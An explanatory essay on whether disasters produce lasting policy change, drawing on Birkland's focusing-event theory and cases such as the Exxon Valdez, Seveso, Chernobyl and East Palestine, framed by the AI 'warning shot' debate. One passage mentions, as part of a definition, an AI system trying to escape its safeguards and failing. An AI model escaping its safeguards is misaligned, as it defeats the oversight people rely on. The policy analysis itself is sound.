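# Do disasters produce lasting policy change? Focusing events, gain-of-function research and AI

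## What a focusing event is and what counts as lasting change

A focusing event is a sudden, rare, harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time and that draws attention to a problem. Oil spills, earthquakes, plane crashes and reactor accidents are the standard examples. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in a 1984 book on how problems reach the agenda, the set of problems that officials are seriously attending to at a given time. Researchers have since used it to study how often disasters change policy and how often the change lasts. Some disasters have ended legislative deadlocks that had lasted more than a decade, while others received heavy news coverage but changed the rules little.

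The answer matters outside political science because people make plans that depend on it, lately in the debate over artificial intelligence. *Warning shots a theory*, a 2026 post in the newsletter The Real AI, reports that many people assume government will do nothing about the largest AI risks before an AI system causes a catastrophe, and that many even hope for one. The post disagrees with them and calls the hope grim. *Preparing for a warning shot*, another 2026 post, argues that pauses, deployment restrictions and mandatory oversight may become open to discussion only after a concrete incident. Even The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), which rejects a purely reactive approach, calls for having bills ready that legislators can pass "the moment the political window opens". Drafting bills and waiting is a sensible plan if disasters reliably bring lasting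 regulation, but a poor one if they seldom bring any or if the rules disappear within a few years.

### The definition and two test cases

Kingdon originally used the term loosely, to cover a crisis or disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on, and even a policymaker's personal experience. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, narrowed it to events that happen at a particular time and place. His definition, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes in full, is precise enough to check against cases. It says that a *potential* focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and that it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or "community of interest", and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time.

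Each part of the definition has a reason, and *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) gives most of them. Because the event is sudden, nobody with a stake in the problem can gain an advantage by preparing for it. Rarity matters because, in a field where accidents are routine, one more teaches specialists little. The harm may lie in the future, so near misses qualify. One of Birkland's main cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which by all accounts killed no one. Concentrated harm draws more attention, which is why plane crashes, where many people die in one place at one time, get more attention than car crashes although flying is safer. And when officials and the public learn of an event together, officials have no time to decide how to describe it before the public knows.

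The word "potential" in "potential focusing event" is there because nobody can tell when an event happens how much attention it will draw. Birkland calls the theory retrodictive because observers learn how focal an event was by watching its effects, which his own work looked for in the following two years. The word also keeps the theory from being circular, since if "focusing event" meant only disasters that changed policy, focusing events would change policy by definition.

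The wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez off Alaska in March 1989 fits the definition about as well as any event could, but the COVID-19 pandemic fits it badly. The right-hand column below shows how DeLeo and colleagues judged the pandemic on each element of the definition, from the standpoint of the United States.

| Element | Exxon Valdez oil spill | COVID-19 in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | No: weeks passed between the first reports from China and spread within the country |
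| Relatively rare | Yes, at that size and in such a place | Yes |
| Harmful, or a sign of future harm | Yes: oil on birds, sea mammals and beaches | Yes |
| Harm concentrated in an area or community | Yes: one stretch of the Alaskan coast | No: worldwide |
| Officials and public learn together | Yes: broadcasters carried pictures from the area in real time | No: officials knew first |

The spill had the effect one would expect from the theory. Congress had failed for fourteen years to pass legislation on oil spills. According to Birkland, public anger at the visible damage ended the deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But the spill's match with the definition only partly explains its effect. Birkland later argued that a spill in an already industrial area would have looked like one more in a long series of environmental harms, and wondered whether this spill would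 have had the same influence twenty years earlier, when pictures were harder to transmit.

The evidence for the verdict on who knew about COVID-19 first is weaker than the table suggests. Chinese officials reported the first cluster of cases on December 31, 2019. The *New York Times* ran a story on January 6, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention activated its incident management structure a day later. A gap of a few days hardly violates the requirement that policymakers and the public learn of an event simultaneously. DeLeo and colleagues' better evidence is that wide coverage began only in February and March, and that President Trump knew early how serious the virus was and played it down.

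More surprisingly, they found that the pandemic dominated the agenda despite the poor fit. They counted mentions of emerging diseases in the *New York Times* and in the *Congressional Record*, the transcript of floor speeches in Congress, for every quarter from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. A rise of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million, was associated with almost 70 percent more entries in the *Record* and over 300 percent more news stories. Those percentages probably understate the effect, because they treat the coefficients of a negative binomial regression (0.706 and 3.394) as proportions. If the model had the usual logarithmic form, the first coefficient means roughly a doubling and the second roughly a thirtyfold increase. The estimates cover only nine months of the pandemic, but no other outbreak in the data had nearly as large an effect on the same scale.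 DeLeo and colleagues conclude that sudden events and fast-worsening statistics lie on a continuum.

So if the pandemic produced less reform than people expected, the reason lies later in the policy process, not in a lack of attention.

### From event to lasting change

Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats reaching the agenda, adoption and implementation as separate problems. Dividing the process further, into six steps, helps in judging disasters. Attention is news coverage and public alarm. The issue reaches the agenda only when officials start exploring what they might do about the failure the event exposed. Someone must then propose a bill or draft rule that connects the problem to a remedy. Adoption is the vote or signature. Implementation is slower and involves writing guidance, hiring inspectors and spending or withholding money. Survival means the rule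 still has effect after the attention has gone.

The response to a disaster can stall at any of these stages. School shootings in the United States repeatedly reach the agenda, but much of what is debated is never adopted. After the 1999 killings at Columbine High School in Colorado, Birkland and Regina Lawrence found that journalists and members of Congress blamed guns, violent entertainment, lax parenting and tight school budgets. Congress enacted a much narrower set of measures: harsher penalties for school shooters, and money for school security and violence prevention. It had the power to do these things, but it cannot easily restrict the content of films and games, and it does not run schools.

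The claim that an event "changed policy" is therefore ambiguous. By the third quarter of 2020 Congress had enacted eleven laws in response to COVID-19, including an $8.3 billion public health measure and a $2 trillion economic relief act. That is a great deal of change if we count laws passed. But DeLeo and colleagues found that the laws provided economic relief, funded testing and care, and loosened rules for existing programs, and that none altered institutions to prevent another pandemic. The crisis was still going on, and they thought it likely that Congress would reform public health once it receded. They also warn that, in general, a new law is not evidence that legislators learned anything, since many such laws simply send more money through existing programs.

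A policy can also be adopted before it can be implemented. On July 20, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy approved a ban on federal funding for certain dangerous experiments with pathogens. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, notified researchers in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy gave agencies 120 days to publish guidance and 90 days to set up an independent review body, so nobody could yet assess a project under the new rules on the day they were adopted. In the meantime, suspect projects stayed under an earlier pause.

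A disaster can easily get the credit or blame for a change that was already under way. Birkland cites the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that the closed circle of officials and legislators promoting nuclear power in the United States had collapsed by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident, and that the civilian nuclear option was by then practically dead. Many people still believe that the accident ended the growth of nuclear power in the country.

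### A test of durability

Durable change is a change in binding rules or institutions that is still in force, with real enforcement, years later, after attention has faded and governments have changed. A reader can check whether a change meets this definition by asking four questions.

1. What legal form did the reform take? A statute, an agency rule, an executive order, a funding condition, a treaty and a voluntary standard can contain the same words and differ greatly in how easily someone can undo them. Repealing a US statute takes another act of Congress. A new president can withdraw an executive order alone.
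2. Was it still in force five years after adoption, and ten? Five years is longer than one presidential term and ten is longer than two. The longer interval also suits the subject, because policy dynamics often take a decade or more to show themselves.
3. Did it survive a change of government, above all a handover to a party that had opposed it?
4. Does anyone enforce it, with inspections, penalties or refused grants?

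The Oil Pollution Act does well on the first three. It is a statute and has stayed in force for more than 35 years under presidents of both parties. It is too early to judge the July 2026 funding ban. The ban is an executive policy, its fifth anniversary falls in 2031, and the next presidential term begins in January 2029.

The ban is also an awkward case for the test. It replaces a 2024 federal oversight policy, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding 'dangerous' life sciences research* says the ban also replaces frameworks from 2012, 2014 and 2017. Read strictly, the 2024 policy fails the five-year check because it lasted about two years. But a stricter rule replaced it, which is very different from repeal. When one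 policy replaces another, the test should be whether the restriction on the risky activity persisted.

None of the four questions asks whether the reform made anyone safer. A bad rule can last for decades.

### Gain-of-function research and warning shots

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines gain of function as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Such mutations often arise in nature, and scientists can also induce them. The policy dispute concerns the small part of gain-of-function research that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. The US Government Accountability Office, in *High Risk Research* (2026), found that this work has advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread, but found no broad agreement on how far it has led directly to vaccines. The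 2026 ban covers dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF), which the policy defines as work that seeks, achieves or substantially risks any of seven listed outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and that could significantly harm society.

AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term's use in AI safety writing to a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano. It defines a warning shot as an AI-caused event that greatly increases concern about existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival. Some writers include an AI system that tries to escape its safeguards and fails, while others require mass death. EA Forum's *Warning shot* requires a global catastrophe. All these definitions describe an event that reveals the risk of a far worse catastrophe.

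That is close to Birkland's potential focusing event, except that under both of these definitions a disaster must cause alarm to count as a warning shot. This causes confusion, because people also speak of warning shots that the world ignored. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, avoids the problem by treating what would make a warning shot succeed as a separate question. Some of its criteria, such as suddenness, match Birkland's. Others are not in his definition: people must attribute the event to AI, they must turn against further AI development, and someone must have a response ready. Attribution, which means establishing what caused an event and who was responsible, is especially relevant to COVID-19 because its origin remains unresolved.

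*Will there be warning shots?* argues that even a remote chance that Covid-19 came from a laboratory should have been enough to get the riskiest pathogen research banned. It was published in August 2025 on If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It says gain-of-function work instead continued "largely unfettered" around the world, and it advises against waiting for an AI disaster to prompt a better response. The US funding ban came eleven months after the piece was published.

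### Four views

There are four competing views of what disasters do to policy. The most hopeful is that disasters lead to reform by exposing failures that governments then learn from and correct. A gloomier view is that attention fades before reform arrives. It draws on the economist Anthony Downs's account of how public interest in a problem surges and then declines. The third view comes from followers of Kingdon, who described problems, proposals and politics as separate streams that only occasionally join. They tend to think that a disaster only gets proposals adopted if somebody had already prepared them. Finally, some critics accept that disasters bring reform, even lasting reform, but think it is often the wrong reform.

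## The view that disasters reform policy

People who expect disasters to bring reform usually begin by arguing that policy rarely changes otherwise. Agencies tend to repeat what they did the year before, companies have built their business around the existing rules, and most legislators have little reason to reopen a question that seems settled. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, point out that scholars have therefore looked mainly to outside shocks to explain why policy changes. They gave the name "disaster-reform hypothesis" to the claim that more frequent or more severe disasters lead to more policy change that reduces risk. A single catastrophe may be too damaging for governments to ignore, or a series of smaller ones may gradually build pressure for reform.

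In *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, Benjamin Grumbles and Joan Manley (1995) argued that Congress needs "nudging" before it responds to environmental problems, and that crises regularly provide it. The discovery of chemical contamination at Love Canal, in New York State, led to Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up toxic sites. The gas leak at Bhopal, India, led to a US law on emergency planning and the public's right to know about hazardous chemicals. Grumbles and Manley acknowledged that Congress does not always respond wisely and sometimes overreacts.

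### How a disaster can break a deadlock

Before an accident, arguments about a safety rule are mostly about probabilities, and the company that runs the ship or plant usually knows more about those than its critics do. An accident gives the critics evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spills* (2023), many people thought that US law before the Exxon Valdez spill relied too much on spillers to clean up and left it unclear who was in charge. The spill made these problems much harder to deny.

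A disaster also lets people see the harm. The US ocean agency, NOAA (2015), credits the pictures from Alaska with moving Congress to investigate and legislate. A table of expected spill volumes probably would not have had that effect.

New people then join the argument. Shipping companies, oil companies, coastal states and a few congressional committees can argue over tanker rules for years while most of the people a spill would hurt stay out of it. Nohrstedt (*The transformative potential of disasters*, 2022) argues that new participants can build pressure for reform. Some may stay involved after the reform passes. The Oil Pollution Act set up two citizens' councils in Alaska which, according to MarineLink's *OPA '90 and Deepwater Horizon*, work with the oil and gas industry on behalf of the surrounding communities.

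A disaster changes a politician's incentives. In a quiet year, a member of Congress can block a safety bill with little political risk, because the voters it would protect have never heard of it, and may earn an industry's gratitude. After a disaster, a rival can campaign against that vote using photographs of the damage. The House of Representatives passed its oil spill bill in November 1989 by 375 votes to 5.

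### Punctuated equilibrium

Baumgartner and Jones, who traced the collapse of the US nuclear establishment to the years before Three Mile Island, explain such episodes with a general theory. They argue that policy in most fields stays nearly the same for long periods and then changes a great deal in a short time. They call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology.

They attribute this to scarce attention. Congress and the president can consider only a few problems at once, so they leave the rest to specialists, typically a subcommittee, an agency and the companies the agency deals with. As long as outsiders accept the specialists' view of the subject (for example, that nuclear power is cheap and modern), complaints go to the same people who made the policy and change little. Once that view changes, other politicians see an advantage in taking up the issue and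 hold their own hearings. The hearings bring news coverage, which draws in more politicians, and the cycle continues until a new arrangement is established.

Government budgets fit this description. Baumgartner, Jones and others found that yearly percentage changes in spending include more tiny and very large changes, and fewer moderate ones, than a bell curve would. If spending adjusted smoothly to events, the changes would roughly follow a bell curve.

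The theory gives optimists a reason to expect reforms to last. A burst of attention is short, but it can leave behind a statute, an agency and a new set of specialists, and the inertia that used to protect the old policy then protects the new one. The theory offers less support for the idea that disasters in particular bring about such changes, since the old arrangement in the nuclear case broke down without one. It also does not guarantee that a sudden change will improve safety.

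### Three disasters and three sets of rules

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from individual cases. In each of the three below, a technological disaster led to binding law that is still in force, although this took between five months and almost six years.

| | Exxon Valdez oil spill | Seveso dioxin release | Chernobyl reactor explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 24, 1989 | July 10, 1976 | April 26, 1986 |
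| Law before | Several partial federal statutes, plus state laws | National rules, with no common European law on major industrial accidents | No worldwide treaty requiring a country to warn others |
| First major law adopted | Oil Pollution Act, August 18, 1990 | Directive 82/501/EEC, June 24, 1982 | Two international conventions, September 26, 1986 |
| Time from disaster to law | Just under 17 months | Just over 71 months | 5 months |
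| Status in 2026 | In force, but the tax that financed its cleanup fund has lapsed | In force in its third version, Directive 2012/18/EU | In force |

### The Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act

Before 1989, Congress had legislated on oil spills piecemeal. The Clean Water Act of 1972 had general provisions on reporting, cleanup and liability. Separate laws covered the Trans-Alaska pipeline, deepwater ports and offshore drilling, each with its own fund. According to the Congressional Research Service, many observers called the result an ineffective patchwork, and legislators had been trying to replace it with a single law since the mid-1970s.

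They failed mainly because of a dispute over state law. Several states had their own liability laws, some stricter than the federal ones, and the shipping industry disliked having to deal with all of them. Supporters of a uniform national system wanted federal law to override the state laws, while opponents insisted that states remain free to set tougher standards, including unlimited liability. Congress also disagreed about whether the owner of the oil should pay as well as the owner of the ship, and about two international agreements whose liability limits might have overridden American ones.

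A double hull can keep the oil in when a rock tears open the outer hull. Shipping companies objected that requiring double hulls would disrupt oil transport and could hurt the economy, and some opponents argued that water entering the space between the hulls might make a damaged ship unstable.

After the spill the stalemate "seemed to disappear overnight," as Grumbles and Manley put it. The states won the central dispute, which is better evidence for the disaster-reform hypothesis than the end of the stalemate. The Act allows them to impose additional liability and requirements, and a 2003 study counted 16 states with unlimited liability for oil spills. Congress also required double hulls on new tankers. The industry got exemptions for some smaller vessels and a long schedule for replacing older ships, but the Act has barred single-hull tankers from operating in US waters since January 2010,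 with a few exceptions, some of which expired in 2015. The Act also let federal officials start a cleanup without waiting for the spiller and required tanker owners to have a plan for a worst-case spill. It made spillers liable for many more kinds of losses, including the lost profits of businesses that depend on damaged property or natural resources.

NOAA's *30 Years Ago*, a timeline of the legislation, shows that Representative Walter B. Jones introduced the bill on March 16, 1989, eight days before the tanker ran aground. Supporters of the hypothesis can reasonably argue that the spill still helped the bill pass, because similar proposals had failed for more than a decade without a disaster and this one became law within a year and a half of one. But the Senate's leadership had also changed. George Mitchell of Maine, who introduced the Senate's bill, had become majority leader only that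 January, and a majority leader has considerable influence over which bills reach a vote.

Other spills followed the Exxon Valdez before the Act passed. On June 23 and 24, 1989, three vessels spilled oil in less than 24 hours, off Rhode Island, in the Delaware River and near Houston. In June 1990, while Congress was still working on the bill, the tanker Mega Borg released 5.1 million gallons into the Gulf of Mexico, almost half as much as the Exxon Valdez had. The final votes were 99 to 0 in the Senate and 360 to 0 in the House. NOAA believes the Alaskan spill alone had not fully shown how inadequate the law was. We can't know what Congress would have done after only one spill, so it is hard to say whether the Act is an example of a single shock or of pressure building up over many events.

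The Coast Guard still applies the Act. In March 2026, a Coast Guard spokesperson listed what a foreign tanker needs before it can transfer cargo in the United States, including a valid response plan, proof that the owner can pay for a spill, and a physical examination of the ship (LaRocco, 2026, *U.S. Coast Guard Debunks Tankers Registering For U.S. Compliance*).

The tax of a few cents per barrel of oil that financed the federal cleanup fund has held up less well. Congress let it lapse from 1995 until 2006, throughout 2019, and again at the end of 2025. It had not been reinstated as of June 2026, according to The Tax Adviser. So far this has done little harm. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) puts the fund's balance at $9.6 billion at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, and the interest alone has recently exceeded what the government takes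 out.

The limits on liability are a more serious weakness. The Act required the president to adjust them for inflation at least every three years. No administration did so before Congress intervened in 2006, and Congress raised only the limits for vessels. The limit for offshore drilling facilities was still $75 million when BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010 and released about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. MarineLink's contributor, who thinks the Act worked better than anyone could have imagined, calls that limit "absurdly low." BP nevertheless paid over $65 billion, because the limit does not protect a company guilty of gross negligence. A more careful company with the same accident might have owed far less. By 2023 agencies had raised the limit to $167.8 million, but this roughly matches inflation since 1990, so even the largest oil spill in US history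 did not lead to a real increase.

The volume of oil spilled each year, especially from tankers and barges, fell sharply in the 1990s. The Congressional Research Service thinks the Act was probably part of the reason, but the disaster itself gave shipowners a reason to prevent spills, whether or not Congress acted. Cleaning up after the Exxon Valdez cost about $2 billion, with a further $1 billion for damage to natural resources.

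### Seveso and the European directives

On July 10, 1976, a runaway reaction at the ICMESA chemical plant in Meda, north of Milan, released a cloud containing TCDD, a highly toxic and long-lasting dioxin. The cloud contaminated the neighboring town of Seveso most heavily. The plant belonged to the Swiss company Givaudan, a subsidiary of Hoffmann-La Roche, and produced trichlorophenol, used to make herbicides. *Seveso, 50 years on* (Magenta 2026) reports that faster production and poor management of procedures contributed to the accident, which exposed thousands of people to dioxin.

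The European Community (the forerunner of the European Union) had no common law on such accidents, and passing one required the agreement of every member government. There were ten member governments when the Community adopted the first Seveso directive. The directive required companies handling dangerous substances to identify the hazards and take measures against major accidents. At the most hazardous sites, operators also had to report to the authorities, and people living nearby had to be told what to do in an emergency.

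By 1982, six years after the Seveso accident, public alarm about dioxin had probably faded outside Lombardy. Anyone who looked for effects within two years, as Birkland did for his American disasters, would have found no directive and might have concluded that the accident had not changed policy. The delay weakens the simplest version of the mechanism, in which frightened politicians vote quickly. It fits better with a version in which the disaster brings a problem to officials' attention and they keep working on it after the public has lost interest. Before Seveso, the British government had already begun working on major hazards because of a 1974 explosion that killed 28 people at a chemical works in Flixborough, England.

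The directive has lasted and expanded. The EU replaced it with a second version in 1996 and a third in 2012, and also amended it after further accidents, including Bhopal and the 2001 explosion at a fertilizer factory in Toulouse. It easily passes the durability test because the duties on companies continued through each change. Those duties are also hard to undo. Member states must write an EU directive into national law, and a newly elected government cannot withdraw from it alone while its country remains in the Union.

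The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) counts 11,059 sites under the directive in 2022, divided into two tiers by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold. Inspectors visited about 65 percent of upper-tier sites at least once a year, and the directive lets authorities inspect the rest on a schedule based on risk. They inspected 86 percent of lower-tier sites at least every three years. Enforcement was weakest for the emergency plans covering the area around a site. Authorities must test these plans at least every three years, but in 2022 they had not done so for 21 percent of the plans. They mostly blamed the pandemic, and some cited shortages of staff and money.

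It is harder to know how many accidents the directives have prevented. The European Commission's *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025) gives an average of under 22 major accidents a year from 2019 to 2022 and describes this as progress. But the Commission is assessing a law that it proposed and oversees. There is also no comparable count from before the first directive, because Europe began collecting accident reports only as a result of it. Serious accidents still happen. Magenta mentions a fire at the Lubrizol site in Rouen in 2019 and an explosion at a chemical plant in Leverkusen in 2021.

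### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

The explosion at Chernobyl's fourth reactor on April 26, 1986, spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The Soviet government did not tell its neighbors. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormal radiation, and Moscow admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed for an explanation. At the time, no worldwide treaty required the Soviet Union to disclose the accident.

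Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated nuclear body, filled that gap in five months. On September 26, 1986, they adopted one convention on early notification and another on assistance. Under the first, if a significant release of radioactivity from a nuclear accident could reach other countries, the country that had the accident must notify them, directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. The second sets out how a country can request help and on what terms others will provide it. The notification convention entered into force in October 1986 and the assistance convention in February 1987.

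This was unusually fast for a pair of global treaties during the Cold War. It helped that the IAEA already had the experts and the drafting experience, and that the harm had crossed borders, so governments in both blocs could see how they would benefit from a warning.

The conventions do well on legal form and survival, since they are treaties and have lasted forty years, through the collapse of the Soviet Union. They do poorly on enforcement, because neither provides for inspections or fines. They were also a modest response to what had gone wrong. A duty to report an accident does nothing to make reactors safer, and it places little burden on the nuclear industry. Governments did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, eight years after the explosion.

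### The trouble with choosing successes

One objection is that these three cases are famous because they led to reform, so looking only at them would overstate how often disasters change policy. Nohrstedt and colleagues studied natural hazards across 85 countries, without selecting for cases that led to reform, and found no general link between disasters and better policy.

Some disasters similar to the three cases led to less policy change. In June 1979 the Ixtoc I oil well blew out in Mexican waters and released some 138 million gallons over about ten months, more than twelve times as much as the Exxon Valdez. Much of the oil ended up on beaches in Mexico and Texas. Congress spent most of the following decade debating oil spill bills. The 2011 accident at the Fukushima plant in Japan received the same top rating on the international severity scale as Chernobyl, but the IAEA's members agreed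 only on a nonbinding action plan. If severity were enough, Ixtoc and Fukushima should have led to at least as much new law as the Exxon Valdez and Chernobyl did.

Defenders of the hypothesis have to concede that three successes cannot show that reform is the usual result of a disaster, or even a common one. But the cases do refute the more pessimistic view that reform after a disaster is always for show or disappears once media attention fades. Chernobyl is the weakest evidence against that view, since no powerful industry had much reason to resist a duty to notify. Tanker owners, however, had a serious economic argument against double hulls, and they lost after years of deadlock. Their successors still have to comply 37 years after the Exxon Valdez ran aground.

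## The view that attention fades before reform arrives

Congress was still interested in oil spills almost seventeen months after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, which is partly why tanker owners lost the argument over double hulls. Skeptics of the disaster-reform hypothesis think such lasting interest is rare. Drafting a bill, holding hearings and finding the votes often takes more than a year. By then most voters are thinking about something else, while the companies the bill would regulate are still paying attention. Skeptics therefore expect most reforms to fail before they are adopted, which is a separate problem from governments later reversing the rules they adopt.

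### The issue-attention cycle

In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that public interest in most major domestic problems rises and falls in a regular five-stage cycle, whether or not the problem is getting worse.

1. **Pre-problem.** Conditions are bad, often worse than they will be later, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events make the public notice the problem, and people assume the country can solve it quickly if it tries.
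3. **Realizing the cost.** People gradually learn that a real solution would take a great deal of money and require sacrifices from large groups.
4. **Decline.** Some people get discouraged, some avoid a subject they find threatening, and others get bored. Meanwhile a newer issue is entering its own second stage.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals.

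The third stage explains why attention falls. Downs thought many problems last because the arrangements that cause them benefit people, often millions of them. Cars produced much of the smog in American cities, for example, and drivers became less enthusiastic about clean air once they saw that it might mean driving less. Downs expected the cycle mainly when a problem hurts a minority, its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and there is nothing exciting to watch once the dramatic pictures stop. A chemical accident in a small town meets all three conditions.

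But Downs also thought that programs and agencies created during the enthusiastic stage almost always survive it and often do some good. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether people recognize the costs before or after the law passes. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) points out that Downs left this order unclear. If the law comes first, an agency will already exist by the time the costs become obvious, and its staff will defend it.

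Peters and Hogwood tested the idea by coding 2,071 occasions between 1933 and mid-1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization. Activity came in bursts and peaked during the period of greatest public concern or just afterward. In five policy areas, they compared the periods before and after the peak decade and found that activity averaged 66 percent higher afterward. This suggests that governments often act before attention fades, which is a problem for the skeptics. But the data would not include a wave of alarm that produced only a failed bill, and Peters and Hogwood acknowledged that governments can reorganize agencies without changing policy.

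### Concentrated and diffuse interests

Even if voters stay interested, they are at a disadvantage against an industry. Suppose a rule would cost six railroads $3 billion and slightly reduce the risk to 30 million people who live near the tracks. Each railroad would have about half a billion dollars at stake, which is enough reason to employ lobbyists every year. Each resident's risk, already small, would fall only slightly, and few residents would write to a senator more than once. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with large stakes organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

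The American legislative process adds to the industry's advantage. Supporters of a bill must get it through committees and floor votes in both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and then get the president to sign it. Opponents only need to stop it at one of these points. Delay also helps them, because any unfinished bill dies at the end of a two-year Congress and its sponsors have to start again.

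### East Palestine and the Railway Safety Act

On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, an Ohio village of about 5,000 people. The MAHA Report's *Rail Safety Bill Clears Key Hurdle* (2026) reports that an overheated wheel bearing had started a fire, which a doorbell camera recorded 20 miles before the derailment. To avoid an explosion, the railroad then burned off vinyl chloride, a carcinogen, from the tank cars, which sent a mushroom cloud over the town. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *After East Palestine crash, a rail safety win but health questions remain* (2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, called the decision to burn the chemicals "flawed."

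The United States has more than 1,000 derailments a year, but few are like this one, and the accident otherwise fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event well. Congress reacted quickly. In March, Ohio's two senators, the Democrat Sherrod Brown and the Republican JD Vance, introduced the Railway Safety Act. Their bill raised fines and required more inspections, more trackside detectors for overheated bearings, and two-person crews on most freight trains. President Biden and Donald Trump both praised it.

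A Senate committee approved the bill in May, but the full Senate never voted on it. In September, Brown told WYSU (2023), a local radio station, that all 51 Democrats and seven Republicans supported the bill, and that four or five more Republicans would probably join them. But Senator Maria Cantwell, who led the bill through committee, later wrote in a letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee that it fell two votes short of overcoming a filibuster.

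Railroads and Republican leaders in the House mostly opposed the bill by asking Congress to wait for the investigators' final report, which they did not expect until 2024. The request was reasonable, but waiting also used up the months when the public cared most. The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite bipartisan push, Congress unable to pass train safety rules* (2023) found that industry groups spent $7.1 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2023, up from $5.3 million in the previous quarter. Some of that money probably went to other issues. The total is also small compared with the billions of dollars that railroads and other businesses say the bill would cost them.

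KCUR's *A flaming train derailment sparked political demands for a new safety law* (2023) reported that by December 2023, wars in Ukraine and Israel and a looming government shutdown had made the derailment seem distant, and that the editor of the trade magazine *Railway Age* called the bill dead. In February 2024, eleven months after the bill was introduced, Senator Ron Johnson told The Intercept (2024) that he had not looked at it. The investigators finished their work that June. *Rail safety bill likely doomed despite high-profile backing* (Lee, 2024) reported that the bill was still stalled in July. It expired with that Congress in January 2025.

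The bill's critics were partly right. A policy analyst told DC Journal (2024) that it was a hasty collection of union priorities that "wasn't targeted at the derailment." That is a fair description of the crew requirement, since the East Palestine train had three people aboard, but not of the detector requirement, since those detectors are meant to find overheated bearings like the one that caused the derailment. A bill that covered only detectors might have won two more votes.

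Downs's explanation fits only part of this. Attention did move on to newer crises, but there is little sign that the public turned against rail safety after learning what it would cost. Railroads would have paid first, although their trade association argues that they would pass the cost on to consumers. The difference in stakes and the 60-vote threshold explain the outcome better.

In February 2026 eight senators introduced a new version of the bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Husted, Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan Railway Safety Act* (2026) lists Jon Husted and Bernie Moreno, the Republicans who had taken over Vance's and Brown's seats, among the eight. In May, President Trump urged House Republicans to add the measure to a large transportation bill, the BUILD America 250 Act. Townhall's *Remember the Train Derailment in East Palestine?* (2026) says the rail measure would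 require detectors every 15 miles instead of every 25 and raise civil penalties from $100,000 to as much as $10 million. The House transportation committee added it on May 21, over its chairman's objections, and approved the package 54 to 11.

The full House never voted on the package. In July the administration asked Congress to attach the rail measure to a temporary extension of existing transportation law if necessary. Ogozalek and Marquette (2026) report in *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* that Shelley Moore Capito, a key Republican committee chair, said she was leaning against this. The current extension runs out on December 11, 2026. Land Line expects Congress to pass another one and leave the long-term bill to the new Congress in January (*Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?*, 2026). Davis (2026), a transportation advocate who would rather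 Congress threw out the BUILD Act, reports in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the Democrat likely to lead the House committee in the new Congress wants to start from that bill.

The Railway Safety Act is still not law almost four years after the derailment. But Ohio passed its own rail safety rules, which an industry group challenged in court, and Norfolk Southern says it has spent over $2 billion on compensation and litigation. Expenses that large give railroads a strong reason to check wheel bearings even if Congress does nothing.

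### The Equifax breach and federal privacy law

Equifax, one of the three main US credit bureaus, disclosed in September 2017 that hackers had stolen personal data, including many Social Security numbers. The breach turned out to affect about 147 million people. The company had failed to fix a known software flaw. Congress held hearings, and in May 2018 it passed a law that mainly loosened rules for banks but also gave consumers the right to freeze their credit files for free. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal agencies and the states.

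Congress has not passed a general law on how companies must handle personal data. It has promised one for more than a decade, according to Biometric Update's *US House committee signals comprehensive privacy push next spring* (2025). *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* (Kerry, 2026) calls new privacy bills a springtime ritual of recent election years. The latest bill, the SECURE Data Act, reached the House in April 2026, and LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee that August.

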